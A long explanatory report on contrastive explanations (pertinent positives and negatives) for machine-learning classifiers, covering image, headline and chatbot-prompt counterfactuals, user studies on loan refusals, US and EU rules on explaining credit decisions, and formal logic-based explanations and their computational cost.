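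LIME was also at a disadvantage because Luss and colleagues limited it to as many segments as the PP had. They did this to make the comparison even, but they also found that participants considered pictures with few segments less useful.

The surveys measured whether people felt an explanation helped, not whether they understood the classifier better. The fraud analysts had rated LIME's information highly without making better decisions. Luss and colleagues considered three more objective tasks and rejected them all. Classifying faces would not test the explanation, because people can recognise a smile without help. Adjusting an input's features suits tables but not images. Guessing the classifier's output would favour methods that reveal more of the face.

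### Rewriting a headline

The same group did use a guessing task for text. Chemmengath and colleagues wanted to explain why a classifier puts a news headline in one of four sections: world, business, sports, or science and technology. Their method, CAT, finds the words that matter most to the classifier, masks them, and fills the gaps with a language model. It can also insert and delete words. It favours candidates that change the class with few edits, read fluently, and clearly change a small number of topics. It measures topic changes with detectors for 42 topics, trained on other news and discussion data.

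The classifier labeled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. Replacing "file" with "tax" changed the label to business. In CAT's explanation, this replacement added the topics entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. The topics are meant to show what information the classifier took from a word, but, as with the faces, they come from separate detectors, and the classifier may never have used them.

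CAT changed the class of all 500 texts tested from each of four datasets. It edited 22 per cent of the words in headlines, while an earlier method, GYC, edited 40 per cent and changed the class of only 42 per cent of headlines. With a different classifier, CAT edited 19 per cent of the words and another method, MICE, edited 42 per cent; both always changed the class. Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss even smaller edits.

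In two studies, 75 people with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business predicted the classifier's output from a headline and its explanation. They did better with CAT than with GYC or MICE. This tests understanding more directly than the ratings of faces, but the objection to classifying smiles applies here too, since most people can guess the section from the headline. Chemmengath and colleagues report no results for people who saw the headline without an explanation, so the studies show which explanation was better or less confusing but not how much any of them helped.

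### When there is no class to change

A chatbot's reply does not belong to a class. In *CELL your Model*, published in June 2024 and revised in February 2025, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar replace the class with a score that compares two replies. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $\mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is the language model's reply to a prompt $x$, they look for

$$\min_x\; f(x_0,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\big(x_0,\mathrm{LLM}(x_0),\mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)\ge\delta .$$

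Here $f$ counts the edits to the prompt, $g$ is the score, and $\delta$ is no longer a perturbation but a threshold that the user sets. One score measures how much less helpful the new reply is than the old one, according to a separate model. Another measures how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one. A third, for summaries, is higher when the prompts are similar but the replies differ.

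The result is an edited prompt and its reply. In one example, Meta's open-weight model Llama avoided a question about the worst part of its job but gave an informative answer when asked about the most important part. The word "worst" had apparently triggered a safeguard.

The simpler of two search algorithms, m-CELL, masks each word of the prompt in turn, has a second language model fill the gap, and scores the resulting reply. It keeps the best edit and repeats this with the remaining words. A prompt of 20 words can take $20+19+\dots+1=210$ calls to the model, and an article of 400 words could take 80,200. The main algorithm, CELL, has a fixed limit on calls. It tries some new edits of the original prompt and some further edits of prompts it has already changed, then drops the less promising ones and uses more calls on the rest. When explaining summaries of news articles, CELL's number of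 calls levelled off for longer articles, but m-CELL's did not.

The table shows CELL's results for 500 prompts about moral questions, using the smaller of two Llama models. "Found" is the percentage of prompts for which CELL reached the threshold, and "edited" is the size of the edit as a percentage of the prompt's length.

| Words replaced together | Less helpful: found | Less helpful: edited | Contradiction: found | Contradiction: edited |
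|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 16 | 58 | 19 |
| 2 | 95 | 21 | 71 | 26 |
| 3 | 95 | 29 | 68 | 32 |

The high success rate for less helpful replies is not surprising, because the score measures how well both replies answer the original prompt, and a good answer to a different question counts as less helpful. Changing the question can also produce a contradiction. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source IBM toolkit that includes both algorithms, which need only the model's text output. In its example, a model answers "Airline" when someone asks for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changes "way to" to "price to", the model answers "$1,099", and the search stops after 10 of its 50 permitted calls because a classifier labels the two answers contradictory. The small edit did change the reply, but the user learns only that the model answers the question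 it receives.

*CELL your Model* compared CELL with having the smaller Llama model rewrite the prompt itself so that the reply would contradict the original one. Only 12 to 15 per cent of these attempts worked, compared with 75 to 85 per cent for CELL. A language model acting as judge rated CELL's prompt closer in meaning to the original in 51 to 61 per cent of cases. As in the comparison between MACEM and LIME, the rival method had one attempt, while CELL could query the model until a prompt worked. The size of the model may matter too. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at making edits that change their own decisions. Prompting the models with rationales made the edits smaller and more like human explanations, but less faithful.

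### What is left of the two lists

CAT and CELL both drop the pertinent positive, which here would be a part of the text that is enough for the same result. They keep the PN as a small change that leads to a different outcome, but the change can now replace or delete words as well as add them, so the PN is an ordinary counterfactual. The language model that fills the gaps keeps the text realistic, as the autoencoder and the image generator did for images. The user now has some say in the foil by choosing the score, which is closer to Lipton's account.

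Language models introduce a new difficulty because they can reply differently to the same prompt. CELL's algorithm scores one reply per edited prompt, so a reply might contradict the original by chance. This is more likely to happen at least once in a search that makes dozens of attempts.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, deal with this by scoring many replies to each prompt. They had GPT-2, an early language model, respond 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. When "horrible" was removed from the prompt, they were positive on average, though many were still negative. Their explanation is a set of words in the prompt such that masking them all moves the score across a threshold, but masking only some of them does not. In tests on political leaning and toxic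 language, the sets contained just over one word on average.

These explanations contain words that are present and whose removal changes the outcome. Neither a PP nor a PN can express this, so applicant 1272's explanation could not include the debt. Averaging does not entirely remove the effect of chance. For political leaning, Goethals and colleagues used ten replies per prompt and a threshold of five. If a headline leads to a right-leaning story 60 per cent of the time, masking a word that makes no difference will still produce fewer than five such stories in about one test out of six.

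*CELL your Model* reports no study with people. It argues that the natural test would be to predict the model's reply, which nobody can do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a more modest test. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users, investigates each case by editing the prompt, and produces an explanation. The test is whether the explanation helps predict how the model behaves on related prompts. For example, a user who has learned that "worst" triggers a refusal should be able to say whether "least enjoyable" will too, without having to predict the wording of the reply.

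## What people refused credit can do with an explanation

Someone refused credit can try to qualify next time or challenge the refusal. An explanation might help with either, but qualifying requires knowing what to change, while challenging the refusal requires knowing what the lender relied on.

### Turning a refusal into an approval

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, tested whether explanations help people reverse a refusal. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them all the same three loan records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. A neural network had scored each record below 0.5, which counted as a refusal. The participants had to edit the values until the score reached 0.5, changing as little as possible. Each participant saw only one type of explanation.

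Four groups received one or three counterfactuals per record, generated by DiCE or opt-aiNet. Opt-aiNet is a search modelled on the immune system that copies promising candidates with random changes and removes near-duplicates. Two other groups saw importance scores for each feature from LIME and SHAP, another scoring method. One group saw the scores as a bar chart and the other as text, both with a table. None of the explanations came from CEM. A control group saw only the loan record.

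| Explanation | Total | Model accepted | Success rate (%) | "Satisfying" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-aiNet, one counterfactual | 30 | 19 | 63 | 3.59 |
| DiCE, one counterfactual | 27 | 16 | 59 | 3.36 |
| opt-aiNet, three counterfactuals | 30 | 20 | 67 | 4.27 |
| DiCE, three counterfactuals | 30 | 19 | 63 | 4.34 |
| Feature scores, bar chart | 63 | 41 | 65 | 4.00 |
| Feature scores, text | 60 | 38 | 63 | 4.08 |
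| None | 60 | 40 | 67 | 3.47 |

The seven totals add up to 300 and appear to be counts of participants. They may instead be counts of edited records, three from each of 100 people, since every total is divisible by three.

The people given no explanation did as well as the best of the other groups. The four groups given counterfactuals succeeded 74 times out of 117, or 63 per cent. With samples this small, the true effect of counterfactuals could range from about 18 percentage points worse than no explanation to 11 points better, so the experiment cannot show that they are useless.

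Around 40 per cent of the attempts with a single counterfactual failed, which is odd because copying its values would have been enough for approval. Some participants may have ignored it. Others may have tried to make an even smaller change, as the instructions encouraged, and narrowly missed approval.

Counterfactuals did seem to help people judge how much to change. The edited records in those groups scored close to 0.5, while the control group's average was the furthest from it. Forrest and colleagues suggest that most people already know that a higher income and a better credit grade help, but not how much of either they need. Feature scores don't provide the amounts either. (The researchers show this with box plots and report no statistical test.)

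People found three counterfactuals more satisfying than one, but were not significantly more successful with them. They found a single counterfactual, the closest match to a PN, about as satisfying as no explanation. The favourable ratings for PNs in the 200-person study of face images also do not show that PNs would help anyone reverse a decision.

The participants could simply type in a higher income, but a real applicant can't, just as applicant 1272 could not directly raise the external risk estimate. The experiment therefore tested whether people understood the model well enough to get a hypothetical application approved, which is easier than qualifying for a loan.

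### Explaining what people get wrong

If people already know roughly what lenders want, an explanation could focus on what they misunderstand. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with exercise advice rather than credit. Their 628 participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose which of seven exercises would suit each one best. They made five choices alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI system (a control group got no help), then five more alone.

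One description was of Natalie, 62, who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which is better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers had trained a separate model on laypeople's choices to predict this likely mistake.

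Buçinca's explanation keeps Natalie's description unchanged and compares the system's answer with the one a person would probably have given. A pertinent negative would instead add something to her description, such as a higher level of fitness, that made the system recommend another exercise.

After adjustment for earlier performance, participants who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted mistake were right in 47 per cent of the final five choices, compared with 39 per cent for those given ordinary explanations and 32 per cent for those given no help. When the system compared its recommendation with a randomly chosen exercise, the figure was 41 per cent, though the difference from 47 per cent was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

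The experiment supports the idea that the choice of foil matters, but its participants were learning to make decisions, so the results apply more directly to loan officers than to applicants. An applicant's foil is nearly always approval, so a lender would instead have to predict what the applicant wrongly believes caused the refusal, for instance low income when the real problem was card debt.

Participants followed the system's wrong advice 58 per cent of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or contrastive ones that predicted their mistake. A clear explanation of a mistaken refusal might likewise persuade an applicant not to challenge it.

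### Specific reasons under American law

American lenders must give reasons whether or not the reasons help the applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Judge Tate summarised it in a federal appeal against the lender Pico Credit, a creditor that takes "adverse action" on an application must notify the applicant and give a written statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets the lender either state the reasons at once or tell applicants they can ask for them within 60 days, according to the text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

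Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

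For credit scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

A made-up scorecard shows how a pertinent negative can fail this test. Applicants can score up to 50 points on each of three factors, and anyone with a total of at least 80 is approved. A lower debt burden earns more points.

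| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt burden | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Payment record | 35 | 32 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 82 | −12 |

By the CFPB's first method, the principal reason is the debt burden, the only factor on which this applicant scores lower than people who were approved. If the base value for debt is zero, a PN can only increase the debt, which would lower the score. The missing ten points must then come from another factor, such as a credit history long enough to earn 35 points instead of 25. That change would reverse the decision, but a notice that gave "length of credit history" as the reason would cite a factor on which the applicant matches people who were approved, and would omit the debt.

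Dropping the additions-only rule would only partly solve the problem. An ordinary counterfactual could include a lower debt, but the smallest change that leads to approval might not involve the factor with the largest shortfall.

A PP can do better, depending on its base values. CEM uses a blank profile, with no debt, no payment record and no credit history. That profile would get 50 points and a refusal, so the applicant's PP would be empty and the notice would contain no reason. MACEM uses typical values. Suppose the typical applicant has the points in the table's middle column. Replacing only the debt score with the refused applicant's 10 points lowers the total from 82 to 67, so the debt burden alone is enough for a refusal. The PP then gives the same reason as the CFPB's method, because both compare the applicant with a typical person.

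This works only if the model approves the typical applicant. If a short credit history had also lowered this applicant's score by 15 points, either factor alone would be enough for a refusal. The sparsest pertinent positive would include only one of them, although both would be principal reasons.

American law requires less than a PN provides in another respect. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It can therefore omit the amounts of change that a PN gives, which Forrest and colleagues found people could not guess. A lender could usefully add a PN to the required reasons but cannot substitute it for them.

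### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law comes closer to requiring a pertinent negative. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

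The Court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result.

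A PN reports only one such variation, and only in a direction that counts as an addition, which may not be enough to show the extent to which her data mattered. The explanation must also let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a PN nor a PP lists all of those data, so the agency would have to add the rest. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that people must be able to understand how their data were used, and notes that the national court decides the dispute.

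The main purpose of the right is to let people comment on an automated decision and contest it. This changes which features belong in an explanation. According to an expert appointed by the Austrian court, the data the agency had to disclose included CK's date of birth, address and sex. Suppose a PN showed that she would have passed with a different address. This would be nearly useless as advice, but it could be her best argument against the decision. Researchers hold such features fixed to make explanations actionable, but doing so could hide the evidence she needs.

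PPs have a similar use if one reads them as changes that make no difference to the decision. An applicant who learns that they would have been refused even with half the debt might look for a mistake elsewhere in the record. But a PP does not show a change that would lead to approval, so it is not the kind of explanation the Court described.

The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court could also check a PN against the real model, which an applicant cannot do.

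### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

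Neither a PP nor a PN describes the system's role, for instance whether a loan officer reviewed the score. The "main elements of the decision" seem closer to the principal reasons for it than to the smallest change that would lead to approval. On the made-up scorecard, the debt burden would surely be one of these elements, but the PN would leave it out. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

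Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, while many of the EU AI Act's other rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2026 for the Act's general application. In July 2026, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed those rules. For credit scoring, the rules on classification, technical requirements and operators' duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 kept its original date because it is in a separate chapter, on remedies, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows.

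Even so, someone refused credit in December 2026 may not be able to rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. If a system was already in use before those rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt today's credit models even after December 2027, until someone redesigns them. But Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which might be enough to give it effect now. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

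### The lender chooses the explanation

On the made-up scorecard, the applicant could get the missing ten points from a longer credit history, a better payment record, or five points from each. Any of these would lead to approval, but CEM returns only one, depending partly on how the lender has scaled the features. If ten more years of history count as a small change, the explanation will cite credit history. The base values, the penalty weights and the starting point of the search can also affect which change CEM returns.

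A lender could exploit the choice of which pertinent negative (PN) to show. It might prefer to mention credit history, which an applicant can only wait to build up, rather than an address, which might prompt a complaint. It could also show a single PN because several would reveal more of the model. A lender that never changes the software's defaults is also making a choice, even if it isn't acting in bad faith. An applicant who sees one PN cannot tell that others exist.

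American law limits lenders' freedom to choose which reasons they state, because they may not omit a principal reason, whatever method they use. But Regulation B does not require them to show a route to approval, so these limits do little to restrict which PN they may add to the notice. Under the GDPR, an authority or court can ask for more information if the one variation a company chose does not explain the decision.

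Showing several alternatives would make the choice less one-sided. Participants in Forrest and colleagues' study found three counterfactuals more satisfying than one. A lender could also let applicants decide which features the search may change. Someone who can pay off a credit card this month but cannot wait years for a longer credit history would ask about the debt. To answer, the lender would need an ordinary counterfactual instead of a PN.

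## What the explanations guarantee across the cases

An applicant who receives a pertinent negative has to trust it, so the method's guarantees about its explanations matter. These guarantees depend partly on choices that researchers made differently in each case.

| Case | What counts as absent | What a PN may do | What keeps results realistic | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Black pixels | Brighten pixels | Optional autoencoder | The researchers |
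| Invoices | Events that do not apply | Add events | Nothing | Company experts |
| Brain scans | Zero correlation | Strengthen connections | Nothing | The researchers, with experts' help |
| Home-equity credit | Lowest value in the data | Raise features | Nothing | Nobody |
| Credit models open only to queries | Median or most common value | Move features farther from that value | Nothing in the tests | One finance expert |
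| Faces | Concepts that detectors do not find | Increase concepts | Image generator | 200 online workers |
| Headlines | Not defined | Replace, insert or delete words | Language model | 75 people with technical or business backgrounds |
| Chatbot prompts | Not defined | Replace words | Language model | Other models |

"Absent" means something different in almost every row, so success in one case is weak evidence of success in another. For example, experts' acceptance of added events on an invoice does not show that raising a credit feature above its lowest value makes sense. The credit cases also did the least to keep results realistic, although people are most likely to act on those results. Most judges assessed whether an explanation matched their expectations or seemed useful, and only the headline readers had to predict what the classifier would do.

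In all the cases that use both pertinent positives (PPs) and pertinent negatives (PNs), the explanations are valid because the search returns only PPs that keep the class and PNs that change it. Anyone who can query the model can confirm this with one query for each PP or PN.

Dhurandhar and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a PP as "minimally sufficient" for the classification and a PN as something whose absence is "necessary" for it. CEM's explanations often don't meet the exact definitions of these terms in logic.

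### Two definitions from logic

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation. Let $v$ be the input, $h(x)$ the class that the model gives to an input $x$, and $c=h(v)$ the original class. An abductive explanation is a set $A$ of features that guarantees the class whatever the other features are:

$$h(x)=c\quad\text{for every } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ on } A.$$

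A contrastive explanation is a set $C$ of features whose change can alter the class while everything else stays the same:

$$h(x)\neq c\quad\text{for some } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ outside } C.$$

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that if any feature were dropped, the condition would no longer hold. Neither definition specifies a base value, and features may change in any direction.

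Suppose a classifier takes three yes-or-no features and outputs class 1 only when $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are off. The input is $(1,0,0)$, and the base value is 0.

| Kind of explanation | Answer for $(1,0,0)$ |
|---|---|
| PP | $x_1$ |
| PNs | $x_2$ alone, or $x_3$ alone |
| Abductive | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together |
| Contrastive | $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, or $x_3$ alone |

The PP is $x_1$ because the blank input $(0,0,0)$ is in class 0 and switching on $x_1$ gives class 1, provided $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay off. The abductive explanation needs all three features because the class could change if any one of them were left free. Switching off $x_1$ would also change the class, but no PN can include this change because PNs only add features.

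CEM returns one PP and one PN, so it would explain that the input is in class 1 because $x_1$ is present and $x_2$ is absent. The input $(1,0,1)$ also fits that description but is in class 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the two lists together "in some sense sufficient for an accurate diagnosis", but in this example a sufficient explanation would need both PNs. They acknowledge that a PN does not list everything that must be absent. They also expect very different classes, such as microwaves and aeroplanes, to have so many PNs that a full list would overwhelm the reader.

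"Necessary" needs a similar qualification. If everything else stays the same, $x_2$ must be absent for the input to remain in class 1. But when a PN contains several features, the input may stay in its class as long as at least one of them is absent. The flu patient's PN was sputum and chills. If adding chills alone would leave the diagnosis at flu, the absence of chills is not necessary for that diagnosis.

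### When the second list contradicts the first

With yes-or-no features, a PN always shows that the PP is not logically sufficient for the class. A PN adds features to the complete input, so the class changes even though everything in the PP is still present. For example, the low-risk invoice would keep everything in its PP but lose its low rating if the vendor were in a high-risk country. The same argument applies to pixels and incomes as long as the PN leaves the PP's features unchanged.

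A PP would be sufficient in the logical sense if adding features could never change the predicted class. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use a condition of this kind for explanations made of concepts, such as "harbour" in a photograph of a ship. Proving that a set of concepts guarantees the class normally requires testing every combination of the remaining concepts. Under their condition, it requires only one run of the model with all the other concepts erased, which is essentially the test that CEM applies to a PP. But if adding features could never change the class, no PN would exist.

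CEM's two lists can both be empty. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, D, E and F. An input belongs to the class if E is off, or if D and F are both on. The example input has D and F on and E off. (The paper prints F as off, but its answers are for F on.) The blank input is also in the class, so the PP is empty. E is the only feature that can be added, and adding it leaves the input in the class because D and F are on, so there is no PN.

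Logic does provide two abductive explanations for this input. One is E by itself, because the absence of E guarantees the class, and the other is D and F together. The contrastive explanations are D with E, and E with F. Each requires switching one feature on and another off, so neither can be a PN.

### The hitting-set duality

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. In the last example, the contrastive explanations are {D, E} and {E, F}. The minimal sets that hit both are {E} and {D, F}, which are the two abductive explanations. For $(1,0,0)$, only the set of all three features hits all the contrastive explanations, $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$.

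Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If the two had no feature in common, one could change the class by changing the contrastive features while holding the abductive features fixed. This contradicts the definition of an abductive explanation, whose features guarantee the class when they are held fixed.

If a set of features includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, then keeping the set's features at their original values guarantees that the class stays the same. This is because any input in another class must differ from the original on all the features of at least one contrastive explanation, so it must differ on at least one feature in the set.

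A feature that can change the class by itself therefore belongs to every abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used this to examine a boosted-tree classifier that separated real MNIST digits from imitations made by a generative network, with 80 per cent accuracy on test images. For a real 6, changing one pixel near the edge was often enough to change the output. The imitations tended to have a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. This pattern was visible in the full set of contrastive explanations, whereas a single PN might have looked like a stray speck.

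The duality holds only when the foil can be any other class. If a user asks why the image is a 3 rather than an 8, the contrastive explanations for 8 alone do not determine the abductive explanations.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A set of features can be called minimal if none of them can be dropped, or if no set with fewer features works. CEM instead minimises a penalty on the size of the changes.

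The difference matters even for the input $(1,0,0)$. Let the features take any value from 0 to 1, and let class 1 lead class 0 by

$$x_1-x_2-x_3-0.5 .$$

The lead is 0.5. Raising either $x_2$ or $x_3$ by 0.5 would cancel it, and so would raising both by 0.25. The sum of absolute changes is the same in each case, but the sum of squared changes is 0.25 for a single feature and 0.125 for the pair. With a margin of zero and no autoencoder, minimizing CEM's objective therefore gives $(0,\,0.25,\,0.25)$ for any value of $\beta$, so the explanation contains two features even though changing one would be enough.

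A set from which nothing can be dropped may still be far from the smallest. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), the smallest sets that provably keep a German Credit prediction contained 31 per cent of the features on average. A greedy method that drops one feature at a time ended with 55 or 66 per cent, depending on the order in which it tried them. (Some of the greedy runs may have hit a time limit, which would also make the sets larger.)

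CEM's search guarantees none of these properties, partly because it can stop at a local minimum. Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless infer that the medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low, because its PN moved it to high risk. Even a perfect search could show this only for changes that add something to the invoice. The invoice involved a risky commodity and a high-risk country, and removing one of those might have been the shortest way to a low rating.

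### How many explanations one decision has

An applicant who sees one PN may be seeing one of dozens. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for boosted-tree models on six datasets. The average decision had 59.2 abductive and 66.8 contrastive explanations on German Credit, but only 1.8 and 2.0 on the Lending loan dataset. PNs would usually have fewer possible feature sets than these contrastive explanations, because a PN can only add to the input.

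Requiring the closest alternative does not settle which explanation to give, because several inputs can be equally close. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis treat "if A had been true, B would have been true" as true when B is true in all the closest situations where A is. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) applied this account to tree ensembles on 21 datasets, measuring distance by the number of features that differ. The computation finished within five minutes for 3,327 predictions and timed out for another 428. For each prediction where it finished, between 1 and 17,697 inputs in another class tied for closest, with a median of 19.

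CEM would break many of these ties by how far each feature moves, so the result would again depend on the scaling.

The 2026 paper also proposes a kind of explanation that lists which features must stay the same for a change to work. For small neural networks, the average explanation changed 2.1 features and required 20.6 others to keep their values, on datasets with 7 to 60 features. A PN doesn't list the features that must stay the same. If the country mattered only because the low-risk invoice's spending was high, the high spending would belong in that list. The framework of Geibinger and colleagues can also include such facts, since it reports what the actual case and the alternative have in common as well as how they differ.

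Another response is to use all the explanations instead of choosing one. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) list all the minimal explanations for finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They score each symbol by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. In the example with D, E and F, each feature would score one half. This treats the features evenly but doesn't identify which of them to change.

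### Changing the settings

The Alan Turing Institute warns that CEM's results can be highly sensitive to its settings, but gives no data. No published study seems to have run CEM on the same inputs under many settings and compared the features it returns.

A margin of zero would probably have given applicant 1272 one reason instead of three. The autoencoder enlarged the pertinent positive for the digit 2 without making the classifier more confident.

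*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) used 100 rounds of random search to tune the methods it compared, and lists separate CEM settings for each dataset. The experiments also required choosing an autoencoder, because Alibi does not specify one. A bank using CEM would have to make the same choices, so two banks with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons.

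Similar people can also receive different explanations under the same settings. Suppose a longer credit history or a better payment record would each lead to approval, and the two changes are almost equally small. A slight difference between two applicants can then lead the search to select credit history for one and payment record for the other. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls this local instability. It cites a result that traditional methods may be unable in general to give similar inputs similar explanations. Returning several counterfactuals for each input helps because, under some assumptions, the sets for similar inputs will contain similar counterfactuals.

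### What a proof costs

Provable explanations rely on verifiers, programs that either prove that no permitted change alters the class or find a change that does. For general neural networks, each check can take exponential time, and Refaeli and colleagues explain that finding the smallest sufficient set of features can require exponentially many checks. Researchers usually settle for a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, and they limit how much the features outside it may change.

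De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report how large a network this approach can now handle. Their largest has about 230,000 non-linear units, which make a network hard to verify, and 17.2 million weights. The next table gives their average results on MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels.

| Network | Non-linear units | Largest change per pixel | Pixels held fixed | Time |
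|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without filters | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Larger, without filters | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 24,600 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

(The unit counts for the convolutional networks are for slightly larger colour images.)

Every set in the table guarantees the class within the stated limit, but for the two convolutional networks the verifier timed out on every pixel it kept, so those sets may not be minimal. A revised definition lets the undecided pixels vary too. Under this definition, a 74-minute run on the largest network found 207 pixels for which a class-changing alteration exists and left 249 undecided.

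The classifier that Dhurandhar and colleagues used for digits has between 50,000 and 80,000 non-linear units, depending on how it treats the edges of the image, so it falls between the last two rows. Proving an explanation for one of its decisions might take an hour or more and require holding hundreds of pixels fixed. CEM explained the classifier's recognition of a 2 with a small piece of the tail.

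The same input can also have several proven explanations. For a network with 100 non-linear units that classifies traffic signs, the average explanation contained 287 or 852 pixels, depending on the order in which the program tested the pixels. *FAME* (2026) proposes a method that needs no such order. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) produces smaller explanations in the same time by starting from a simplified network and refining it, but its experiments still had a time limit of 10,000 seconds per traffic sign.

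Explanations are easier to prove for credit data because there are fewer features and a lender can choose a model that suits the proof. Refaeli and colleagues built networks that add up separate terms, each depending on only a few features. Their network for the FICO data was 74 per cent accurate. Its smallest provable explanations contained 21 per cent of the features and took about 12 minutes to compute, on average. For German Credit, an explanation took about three and a half minutes. The guarantee holds only if no feature outside the explanation changes by more than 0.1 on the network's input scale. Like CEM's base values, this limit restricts what values those features can take.

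### The case for the weaker notion

The best argument for pertinent positives and pertinent negatives is that they are short and can be computed for models that no verifier can handle. As Zhang and Darwiche note, methods that only query a model can scale better but lack hard guarantees.

A stronger guarantee can also make an explanation less useful. On the made-up scorecard, the refused applicant had 70 of the 80 points needed for approval and could score up to 50 on each factor. A perfect score on any one of debt, payment record or credit history would have led to approval. The only abductive explanation therefore contains all three factors, whereas a PP with typical base values singles out the debt, because it compares the applicant with a typical person instead of with every possible one.

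The weaker notion does require more careful wording. For this applicant, the explanation should say that these features would be enough for a refusal if everything else were typical. Saying that they are enough for a refusal would be false. A PN should likewise come with the condition that nothing else changes and a note that other changes might also work.

This compromise is less necessary for small models. The network in the FICO tutorial has 262 weights, while those in the 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues had between 273 and 1,121. For the networks in that paper, computing a change of class with a proven list of what must stay the same took 0.31 seconds on average. If the tutorial's network uses the same kind of units, applicant 1272 could probably have had an explanation with a proof.
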